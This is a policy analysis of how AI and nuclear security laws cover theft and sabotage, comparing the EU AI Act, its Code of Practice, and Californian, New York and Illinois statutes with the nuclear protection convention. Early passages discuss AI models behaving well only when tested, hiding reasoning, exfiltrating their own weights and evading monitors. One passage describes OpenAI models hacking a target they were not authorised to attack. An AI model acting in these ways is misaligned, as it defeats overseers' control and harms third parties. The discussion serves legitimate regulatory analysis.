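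But a developer may not find the defect in time, because models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and may behave well only then. Access controls limit the damage in the meantime. A safety rule would address whether the developer should have built or used the system at all, whereas a security rule would address whether the developer gave the system too much access and monitored it too little. One event could breach both rules, so there is no need to choose between them.

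The practical objection is that some measures designed for people work less well on AI systems. A two-person rule helps because two employees may have different loyalties. Copies of one model are likely to share the same fault, so having one copy approve another's request doesn't give the same protection. The same problem affects AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how much known bad behaviour such monitors catch, how often they raise false alarms and how far they can be trusted.

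On the other hand, a developer can examine an AI system in ways that would be illegal or impossible with an employee. It can record everything the system does and repeatedly place it in a "honeypot", a situation where the system appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave. The developer can also train a second model to misbehave and check whether the monitoring catches it.

Developers can also read the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, but this method may have become less reliable for some models. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning at least twice, which could teach a model to hide what the trainers disliked.

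A drafter could get most of the benefit of calling an AI system an insider without using the label, by requiring protection against "unauthorised action by any person or automated system with access". Under that wording, nobody would have to decide whether an AI system is a person, or whether one that deleted the weights did so maliciously or by mistake. Delaney and colleagues leave ordinary errors out of their guide, but the owner loses the weights in both cases. The clause would need a limit based on harm, because otherwise it would cover an AI assistant that opened the wrong folder.

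### Break-ins by a developer's own AI systems

Even that wording might not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models carried out during a test of their hacking ability. It was an intrusion into another company's systems, not a theft of weights, and it did not damage OpenAI's models or data centres.

The models were outsiders to Hugging Face, so a duty to protect its systems against intrusion would cover what they did, unless the drafter had limited the clause to acts by people. They were closer to insiders at OpenAI, because they were running on access that the company had given them. Insider misuse is the nearest description, but OpenAI had told the models to hack, though it had not permitted them to attack that target.

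A rule that requires a developer to protect its own weights and compute doesn't clearly require it to protect third parties from its models. To cover such break-ins, a law would need a separate containment duty, requiring the developer to keep AI systems within the networks and tasks it has authorised. The duty would have to apply during testing, because a duty that began at a model's release would have come too late in this case.

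The two duties would share some measures. An isolated network that stops weights from leaving can also stop an AI system from reaching outside targets. But a developer might guard its weights perfectly, perhaps by keeping them on a server that no program can read directly, while an AI system running on those weights attacked someone else over an open internet connection.

A duty of containment would be demanding, and it is uncertain how reliably any developer could meet it as models become better at hacking. A duty to report could be broader. Delaney and colleagues want developers to disclose any concerning autonomous behaviour during internal use, including attempts at unauthorised actions that cause no serious harm. They also want each developer to explain why serious misbehaviour in a competitor's model wouldn't occur in its own. A near miss at one company would then prompt checks at the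 others, even if it involved no break-in or loss of weights.

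## Which threats do current AI laws cover?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to be secure. The American states that have passed AI laws mostly require developers to describe their security publicly and follow that description. This difference can matter more than which threats a law lists, because developers that set their own standards can set them low.

### Duties to publish and duties to be secure

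A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public or a regulator what it does, while a performance duty requires it to reach a stated result or standard. A developer that keeps its weights on staff laptops and says so on its website has met a disclosure duty but would fail almost any performance duty.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines the two. It requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and to implement and comply with that framework (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the text). A developer that promised a two-person rule for access to its weights and then quietly dropped it would break the law. But the developer decides what to promise. A legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very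 light-touch" and notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a performance duty by requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against unauthorised access to their models, misuse and unsafe modification. The precautions would have had to account for "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-funded hackers who usually work for a state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

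There is a decent case for the lighter approach. Legislators know little about what good AI security looks like, and even RAND's experts disagreed about the upper security levels. A statute that fixed the measures in 2025 might require the wrong ones by 2027. Publication lets customers, journalists and competitors compare companies' promises, and the duty to comply lets a state enforce what was previously only company policy.

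SB 53's weakness is that a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's reported decision in May 2025 to stop covering threats from some of its own employees would probably have been lawful under this rule.

Published documents are also a poor way to judge security, because the most informative details would help an attacker. SB 53 therefore lets developers make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years, but the public may learn little more than that a developer "restricts access" to its weights.

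The penalties are also unlikely to deter companies. Amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a minor expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions training one model. A public finding that the company had lied about its security might cost it more in lost business.

A disclosure duty seems a sensible start when nobody has written a usable standard, which was roughly the case when California passed its law. The justification for requiring only disclosure is weaker now that RAND has published 262 detailed controls for SL3.

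### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. A provider is broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Systemic risk is risk that comes with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations), a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The requirement applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*.

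The article imposes a broadly worded performance duty. It names no act or attacker, so on its face it covers theft and tampering by insiders, criminals and states. What it requires depends almost entirely on the word "adequate", which the article doesn't define.

The Act's recitals are an explanatory preamble that guides courts but creates no duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* repeats the duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The full recital mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. If "algorithms" includes training methods, a regulator could argue that adequately protecting a model includes protecting the know-how behind it. A provider would answer that the article refers to the "model", and that a preamble can't add to the assets the article covers.

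The Act also leaves unclear when protection must begin. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 55, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only internally, perhaps to automate its own research, even though that model may be the one most worth stealing.

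### The European Code of Practice

Because "adequate" is vague, the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty and must show compliance another way.

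Each signatory to the Code must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it defends against. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the goal to include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The Code describes the non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the target. This description almost exactly matches RAND's OC3 attacker.

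The Code covers states only as "other expected threat actors". A leading developer could hardly claim to expect no interest from foreign intelligence services, so in practice it may have to name them. But the Code doesn't specify how strong a state operation the developer must withstand, so it could plan for a state's routine operations and leave out its top-priority ones.

The definition of insider threats is unusually wide. It covers senior management, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models and systems that have access to sensitive resources. It even covers accidental leaks, which may not involve a hostile insider.

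An appendix to the Code sets out the measures:

- The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and limits how much data can leave through the interfaces that reach them.
- It runs background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased weights.
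- It confines models to sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to send out its own weights.
- It checks training data for signs of tampering.

A signatory to the Code may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. This flexibility is reasonable, since small and large developers may need different tools, but it makes the Code's minimum level of security less firm than its objectives.

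Most of the measures protect secrecy. The security commitment covers risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, but doesn't mention sabotage. The appendix partly makes up for this with checks on training data, vetting of people who can alter weights and a team to recover from breaches. It doesn't include a spare copy of the weights in another region or reserve power. It is less clear whether the measures cover misuse by an authorised employee who takes nothing, because the appendix requires companies to limit who has access but not to check what those people do with the model.

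A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The commitment also stops applying once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The capability exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. It makes less sense for sabotage, because an attacker who tampers with an exempt model that a hospital relies on can harm patients however good the free alternatives are.

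The Code exempts models that are weaker than an open model, so the exempt group grows each time someone publishes a stronger open model. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. The Act doesn't exempt weaker models, so a provider that left one unprotected might satisfy the Code and still breach Article 55.

The Code requires signatories to secure a model throughout its life, including during development before release, which settles much of the argument about internal models for those companies. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This covers both cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, even when the model exfiltrates its own. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The July 2026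 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models looks like the kind of event the five-day rule was written for, since the rule applies even if nobody is hurt.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists powers to request information, access models and recall them. The Commission can therefore ask any covered provider, whether or not it signed the Code, which attackers it prepared for and what evidence it has that its defences work. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

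Signatories have to supply much of this information without being asked. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and, for each model, a report covering the Security Goal, the measures taken and how well those measures match outside guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. They may redact the model report only under national security laws that bind them. This avoids the main problem with public disclosure, because officials can read details that would be dangerous to publish.

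It is unclear whether the AI Office has the staff to use these reports well. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. An understaffed regulator could end up checking only that reports exist, which would turn a performance duty into something close to a disclosure duty.

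### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers weight security in a single item of the framework. That item requires "large frontier developers" to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". These are developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The phrase "internal or external parties" is well chosen because it covers employees, contractors, criminals and foreign states without a list that could be incomplete. "Transfer" covers a hacker who copies the weights and an employee who uploads them to a personal account. "Modification" covers most tampering with the weights and probably covers deleting them, though a defendant could dispute that. Unauthorised use is neither transfer nor modification, so the clause doesn't cover an engineer who uses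 an unreleased model for fraud.

The word "unreleased" in SB 53 could cause confusion because many companies sell online access to a model without letting customers download the weights. The law has a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and the drafters didn't use it here. The better reading is therefore that the weights of such a model remain unreleased, and the developer must still explain how it protects them.

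The clause may also miss copies saved partway through training. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training has used more than 10^26 operations, and defines model weights as parameters "in a frontier model". A copy stolen before training reaches that number may not qualify, even if it already performs well.

An AI system probably doesn't count as a "party", since the word more naturally refers to people and organisations. But another item in the framework requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight. SB 53 therefore covers unauthorised action by AI systems, but mainly as a safety problem and only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

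SB 53's reporting rule is much narrower than its weights clause. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating model weights without authorisation is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable American model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell the state.

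Legislators limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, one of the changes that the Assembly committee's analysis says were made to address opposition. Companies can fairly object that reporting every attempted login would bury the useful reports, but a completed theft of weights is not routine. Its harm may appear months later in another country, where nobody can trace it to the stolen copy. If companies must report only thefts that cause injury, the state will learn of most thefts too late, if at all.

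The rule probably wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face either. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is when a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's systems doesn't meet that test by itself.

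### New York and Illinois

New York initially defined incidents more broadly. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, listed theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and "escape" of model weights. A listed incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. "Escape" seems to have covered a model that copied out its own weights.

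That version never took effect. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. New York's law therefore probably has about the same scope as California's, and probably also fails to cover thefts that injure nobody. The similarity does let a developer follow much the same rules in all three states.

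New York will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement. From January 2027, a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The state can use these filings to identify which companies the other duties bind, but the filings do not directly improve security.

The weights clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, uses the same words as California's. The act also requires injury or death before a theft of weights becomes a reportable incident, though developers have only 72 hours to report one. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later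 ones. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

The main innovation is the audit, which Illinois is the first state to require, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though access can be limited to the developer's premises if necessary. The auditor must report any material deviation from the requirements, and the developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

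An audit like this should catch a company that breaks its security promises, but not necessarily one that promises too little. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which on security mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework. A developer could publish a plan to resist only amateurs, carry it out and receive a clean report. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have been given real authority, and that might expose an executive who bypasses safeguards. But because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the audit only partly protects against such an executive.

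Illinois may also let a federal rule take the place of its own. A developer counts as complying with SB 315 if it complies with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The federal document must have equivalent incident reporting and audits, and a substantially equivalent way of dealing with catastrophic risk. None of these conditions mentions model weights. The Illinois agency would have to check that a federal substitute covers the theft and modification of weights, or developers could be accidentally released from the state's requirement to protect them. California's version is safer because a federal rule can replace only the section on incident reporting.

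### Federal export rules and promises

Federal efforts have relied largely on export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

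The rule was closer to a security obligation than most export controls are, because it attached conditions on physical, cyber and personnel security to some of the authorisations that data-centre operators could seek. It applied to companies that the state laws leave out, but only if they wanted such an authorisation. A domestic data centre that didn't need one had no new duty to guard against theft or sabotage.

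The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it. Anthropic reportedly received a letter about export licences in June 2026. Like other export controls, such a requirement doesn't oblige the company to prevent theft or sabotage unless the licence carries security conditions.

Executive orders, such as Executive Order 14409, direct federal agencies. They can bind a private developer only through a contract or a power that Congress has already granted. A president can therefore fairly quickly make security a condition of selling AI to the government, but needs authority from Congress to impose a general duty on every developer.

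In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, the heads of six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The committee is relevant to misuse by executives, which most of the binding laws barely address. But the accord doesn't specify which attackers the internal controls must stop, and a company that fell short would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

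Some bills in Congress would deal with parts of the problem. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips and require sellers to report signs of diversion. This would help prevent smuggling, but it wouldn't protect chips from sabotage or weights from theft. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Testing could show which models need the strongest protection, but requiring developers to provide it would take a separate rule.

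### What the laws leave out

The state laws bind developers, even when someone else runs the data centre. Article 55 has a milder version of this problem. It requires a provider to protect its model's physical infrastructure, but a provider that rents the infrastructure has to pass that duty on by contract. A small developer may have little power to change a large cloud company's terms.

Europe partly fills this gap with a general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive. It requires cloud companies and commercial data centres to prepare for all kinds of hazard, including physical ones. It doesn't count a data centre that a company owns and runs only for itself as a data-centre service. A developer that built its own site might therefore be covered only by Article 55, while one that rented space in a commercial data centre would also benefit from NIS2's requirements on the operator.

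Physical sabotage is the clearest omission in the state laws, since their security clause protects only weights. In Europe, it is unclear whether "cybersecurity protection" of physical infrastructure includes protection against arson. The EU's Cybersecurity Act supports a broad reading, because it defines a cyber threat to include any event that could damage or disrupt network and information systems. But the Code treats data centres mainly as places where someone might access the weights. Signatories should restrict entry and inspect for unauthorised people and devices, which might keep an arsonist out but wouldn't keep a model running after a fire.

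The Gulf strikes suggest that operators don't have enough financial incentive to prevent physical sabotage, because they don't fully share the losses of customers whose data is permanently lost. This weakens one argument for leaving sabotage out of security obligations, which is that operators already have every reason to prevent it because they lose money as soon as a data centre stops.

None of these instruments clearly protects training methods. California's clause covers only weights, so it would not have applied to the files Linwei Ding took from Google. The Code's general controls on networks and accounts would have helped protect such files, but its more specific measures concern model parameters. Legislators may have left methods out on purpose because of the cost of protecting everything researchers know, but that cost is a weaker reason to leave out code and internal documents.

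Current AI laws cover misuse by a company's leadership, but offer limited protection against it. The European Code counts senior management as a possible insider threat, but the vetting and training it requires do little to restrain a chief executive. Its rules on company structure may help more. A signatory can meet them by, for example, giving a board committee oversight of risk and assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, and the final amendments removed contractors. An engineer without those responsibilities who saw the chief executive secretly altering a model would have to rely on general employment law.

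### The laws compared

The state column below describes California and Illinois, and New York's amended law follows the same template. The table includes the export rule for comparison, although the government never enforced it.

| Element | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | EU Code of Practice | State laws | Federal export rule of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Model and its physical infrastructure | The same, with the most detailed measures for unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Weights of closed models; advanced chips |
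| Act | None named, so potentially any | Theft, unauthorised access and release; some tampering | Modification and transfer | Export without a licence |
| Actor | None named, so potentially anyone | Non-state attackers at about OC3; insiders, including executives and AI systems; others the developer expects | "Internal or external parties"; doubtful for AI systems | The exporter |
| Stage | Once on the market; earlier stages open to argument | Whole life, until publication or secure deletion | From the point where training passes 10^26 operations until release of the weights | Transfer abroad |
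| Duty holder | Provider | Provider that signs | Developer with revenue above $500 million | Exporter; some data-centre operators that seek authorisation |
| Harm | Systemic risk | Systemic risk; models weaker than a downloadable one are exempt | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Harm to national security |
| Kind of duty | Performance | Performance, against attackers the signatory partly chooses | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own plan; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Licensing, with some security conditions |

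## How did nuclear security law widen from theft in transit to sabotage?

Nuclear security law began with a gap much like the one in the American state AI laws, which protect a model's weights but not the data centre that runs it. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), adopted in 1979, required states to protect civil nuclear material only during international transport. It did not require them to protect reactors against sabotage, or even to guard plutonium stored within their own borders. In 2005 states adopted an amendment that filled most of these gaps, and it entered into force in 2016. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's page *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) and its Amendment*, the two are still the only legally binding international undertakings on the physical protection of civil nuclear material and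 facilities.

### The convention of 1979

The convention's drafters knew about sabotage. In September 1975 the IAEA's member states had passed a resolution on the urgent need to reduce the risk of both theft and sabotage. The first draft of the convention, which the agency circulated in June 1977, covered nuclear facilities as well as material and transport, according to the official record of the talks, the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1982). By October 1979, when 58 states and the European Atomic Energy Community finished negotiating, the text no longer covered facilities.

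Governments probably found transport the easiest part to agree on. A shipment of plutonium may pass through several countries, so they have to agree on who guards it at each point and when responsibility moves from the sender to the receiver. A power station stays in one country, and many governments saw its security as a domestic matter. The original treaty, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, preserves each state's sovereign rights over nuclear material at home, apart from a few express commitments. An advisory group had also asked in February 1977 for a convention specifically on transport.

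Within these limits the protective duties were fairly strict. A member had to protect material at set levels on its territory, ships and aircraft, and could export it only with assurances of the same protection for the whole journey. But the journey legally ended when the shipment reached the receiver's site, so the convention's standard of protection applied if thieves attacked the lorry a mile from the gate, but not if they waited until it had unloaded.

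The criminal provisions were broader. Members had to punish the theft of civil nuclear material, and help one another recover it, even if it had never left the country. They also had to punish anyone who unlawfully used or dispersed it in a way likely to kill or seriously injure people. A worker who stole plutonium from a laboratory in his own country therefore committed an offence under the convention, even though the convention did not require the laboratory to secure the plutonium.

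Attacks on nuclear sites were already happening. In January 1982 someone fired rockets at the unfinished Superphénix reactor in France, and that December a man who worked at the Koeberg power station in South Africa planted bombs there. Neither attack released radiation, because the reactors hadn't started up. Even if the convention had been in force, it would not have required either government to guard its site.

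### From the first complaints to the amendment

In 1999 some countries began to express concern that the convention was incomplete. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006), the official record of the conference that later amended the convention, a meeting of experts concluded in May 2001 that states needed stronger rules and recommended an amendment. A second group, of lawyers and technical experts, met to draft one in early September 2001, a few days before hijackers attacked New York and Washington.

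The attacks made it much harder to argue that a power station's security concerned only its own government. But the process had already begun, and it remained slow. The drafting group finished in March 2003 with some provisions still in dispute. Austria and 24 other states formally proposed a text in July 2004, and a conference in Vienna adopted the amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005. Two thirds of the members then had to ratify it, so it didn't enter into force until 8 May 2016.

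The conference's president warned delegates that the text was a package, and that if they reopened it they might never reach agreement again. They still made some small changes. Thirteen countries wanted several of the offences to cover substantial damage to the environment as well as death, injury and damage to property. Delegations had been evenly split on this at an earlier meeting, but the final text includes it. Japan pointed out that the draft would punish people who organised a theft but not people who organised an attempted theft, and the conference fixed this too.

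The conference did not adopt Paraguay's proposal to cover other radioactive material and the places that hold it. The CPPNM therefore still doesn't cover a radioactive source from a hospital, which a terrorist could put in a dirty bomb. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Amendment to Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008), a report that recommended American ratification, notes that a separate convention on nuclear terrorism covers such material.

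### What the amendment added

The duty still falls on states, but the amendment widened almost every other element of the convention's scope.

| Element | Convention of 1979 | Amended convention |
|---|---|---|
| Asset that states must protect | Civil nuclear material | Civil nuclear material and civil nuclear facilities |
| Stage | International transport | Use, storage and all transport, including at home |
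| Acts that states must guard against | Mainly theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Duties after an attack | Help to recover stolen material | The same, plus limiting the radiation from sabotage and warning states it may reach |
| Offences | Theft, fraud, threats and dangerous use of material | The same, plus smuggling, sabotage of facilities, and organising or contributing to an offence |

A new Article 2A sets out what each state's system of protection must aim to do. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), an unofficial copy of the amended text, gives four objectives:

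- protecting nuclear material against theft;
- finding and, where appropriate, recovering missing or stolen material;
- protecting material and facilities against sabotage;
- reducing the radiological consequences of sabotage.

A state must therefore act both before and after each kind of attack. For sabotage, it must prepare to limit the release of radiation in case the guards fail to stop the attacker.

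The convention defines sabotage as any deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that "could directly or indirectly endanger" people or the environment through radiation. The saboteur can be an employee who closes a cooling valve or a hacker who closes it from abroad, and nobody has to be hurt. An act that could not create such a danger isn't sabotage under the convention, however much other damage it does.

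That limit may exclude some serious attacks. In 2014 an insider at Belgium's Doel-4 nuclear power plant drained the oil from its steam turbine, and the plant stayed shut for months. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes this as sabotage. A lawyer could argue that the convention doesn't cover it, because the turbine is outside the part of the plant that holds radioactive material. Another could reply that a sudden turbine failure might endanger the reactor "indirectly". The definition of a nuclear facility is similarly limited to sites that handle nuclear material and could release significant radiation if damaged, so an unfinished reactor with no fuel probably still falls outside it.

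Attacking a nuclear facility is an offence under the convention only if the attacker intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage through radiation, or knows that the attack is likely to do so. The duty to protect is broader, so states must guard against some acts that the convention doesn't require them to punish. This seems right, since guards have to stop an intruder before anyone knows what the intruder intended. The other new offences cover people who may never go near a nuclear site, such as those who smuggle material across a border or organise a theft.

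A state that learns of a credible threat of sabotage in another member's territory must also decide how to inform that member as soon as possible. After an attack, the state where it happened must inform any other states the radiation is likely to reach. No state has to share information that would jeopardise its own security, so an intelligence service that learned of a plot could still withhold some of what it knew.

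The amendment then lists twelve fundamental principles, most of which concern how a state should organise its protection. Three bear closely on which threats it covers:

- Protection should rest on the state's current evaluation of the threat. If drones begin to attack power stations, a state should take them into account even though the convention never mentions drones.
- Organisations should give due priority to security culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that make staff take security seriously.
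- Defence in depth requires several layers of protection, including technical, personnel and organisational ones, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces others.

NTI illustrates a failure of security culture with the case of a guard at the Nevada National Security Site, who reported in 2017 that she had suffered sexual harassment, an assault during training, and reprisals for speaking out. Guards can hardly trust colleagues who attack them to help stop an armed intruder, and staff who expect reprisals will report fewer threats.

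Under other principles, the licensed operator has the main responsibility for protecting its site, the regulator should be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy, and everyone concerned should practise the emergency plans.

### What the amendment left out

The amended convention does not apply to material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes, or to any facility containing it. The original convention had excluded such material by covering only material used for "peaceful purposes". American officials told the Senate committee that several countries had tried to weaken this limit during the negotiations, some by explicitly including military stocks. They said the amendment spelled out the exclusion to protect national security. The exclusion leaves out most of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, which is held by military programmes, although a thief would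 have no reason to prefer civil plutonium. But the states with nuclear weapons would probably not have accepted a treaty that gave other governments a say in how they guard those weapons, and the amendment would have achieved much less without those states.

The convention also excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, and the official duties of military forces at other times, to the extent that other international law governs them. Brazil and some other countries had found this wording difficult to accept. Cuba argued that it narrowed the convention and could weaken the protection of nuclear sites. The amendment partly addresses this concern by stating that nothing in it authorises the use of force against peaceful nuclear facilities. Cuba took that to mean that states had promised not to attack such sites. On a plainer reading, the clause only says that the amendment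 does not authorise an attack, and leaves the legality of an attack to the UN Charter and the law of war.

Argentina wanted the convention to define "military forces", as other terrorism treaties do. The final text doesn't, and the Senate committee recommended that the United States attach its own interpretation. Under that interpretation, riots and isolated violence don't count as armed conflict, so a rioter couldn't use the exception to avoid prosecution. Civilians who support the military are exempt only if they are under its formal command. An AI treaty that copied the exception would need to be at least as precise, because many hackers who work for states are contractors or intelligence officers rather than soldiers.

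A state may also exempt nuclear material from the full system of protection if it reasonably decides that the material doesn't need it, given the material's type, quantity and attractiveness to a thief and the current threat. The United Kingdom, supported by Belgium, proposed this in 2002 to keep very small quantities out of the regulatory system. Other negotiators considered covering these quantities under the principle of graded protection, but the British objected that grading should decide how much protection material gets, not whether it gets any. Exempt material should still receive "prudent management practice", which is roughly the care a sensible owner would take anyway.

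### Why the principles are only binding where "reasonable and practicable"

States must apply the twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". This phrase qualifies only the principles, not a state's duties to maintain a system that aims to prevent theft and sabotage, to pass the necessary laws and to put an authority in charge. However, the system need only be "appropriate", which gives governments considerable discretion.

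Patricia McNerney, a State Department official, told the Senate committee that the phrase had been a "bottom-line requirement" for the United States and many other governments. Some members had no nuclear material and others had advanced nuclear industries, so each needed to adapt the principles to its own programme. This is a fair argument, since a country with one small research reactor doesn't need the same institutions as France.

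The wording also suited the United States. Officials testified that the country would need no new security regulations, because its existing practice already met the protective duties. For the Americans, the amendment was mainly a way to raise standards in other countries. The committee said that badly guarded material abroad could threaten the United States however well it protected its own.

Argentina had the opposite worry, that the draft gave mere principles too much legal force, and suggested that states should only have "regard" to them. The conference kept the stronger word "apply", but the qualification makes a breach hard to prove. A government can usually claim that a measure it skipped wasn't practicable, and the convention provides no international inspectors to check. Members can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice unless they have opted out, and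 the Senate committee recommended that the United States opt out.

### The IAEA's recommendations

The IAEA's non-binding advice covered sabotage in detail well before the treaty did. Ha-Vinh, a member of the agency's legal division, explained in its magazine that the agency has no authority over how states protect nuclear material, except in a narrow case set out in its founding statute. But it could advise governments that wanted help. It first issued recommendations in 1972 and revised them in 1975 and 1977. It revised the document, known as INFCIRC/225, again in 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011.

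The 1999 revision added nuclear facilities to the title and gave sabotage its own chapter. It also advised states to base their protection on a design basis threat, which could be an insider or an outsider. States that followed the revision were already protecting power stations against sabotage when diplomats began to draft the amendment.

The IAEA wrote the 2011 edition partly to match the amended convention. Under the 2011 edition, each state decides how much radiological harm it considers unacceptable, and operators provide stronger protection where sabotage could cause more harm. The edition also covers attacks from the air and stand-off attacks, in which attackers strike from a distance without having to get past the fence. It recommends protecting the computers used for security, safety and nuclear material accounting against hacking and falsification.

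The agency is now revising the recommendations again. Its priorities include insiders, emerging threats, computer security and new technologies. NTI has proposed wording for many of these, though member states may not accept it. The table compares some of NTI's proposals with the 2011 edition.

| Topic | 2011 edition | NTI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | A warning that they can use access, authority and knowledge to get round protections | Permanent programmes against insider threats, with regular reviews |
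| Computers | Protection for systems used in security, safety and material accounting | Protection for a plant's other digital systems and its sensitive data as well |
| Attack from a distance | Protection against the stand-off attacks that the state expects | Attacks using new technologies, including digital ones |
| Changes in the threat | A process for describing the attacker | Continuous monitoring and prompt warnings to operators |
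| Testing | Checks that defences match their design and requirements | Mock assaults at the most dangerous sites, and testers independent of the security staff |
| Number of sites | Nothing | Fewer sites and smaller stocks of weapons-usable material |

NTI also wants the IAEA's more detailed guides to set a minimum threat for power stations and the most dangerous material. This minimum would include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-trained and well-armed outsiders who can split into teams, and cooperation between the two. It would also include hacking, drones and plausible methods that nobody has yet used. A fixed minimum would stop a government from assuming a weak attacker because that is easier to defend against.

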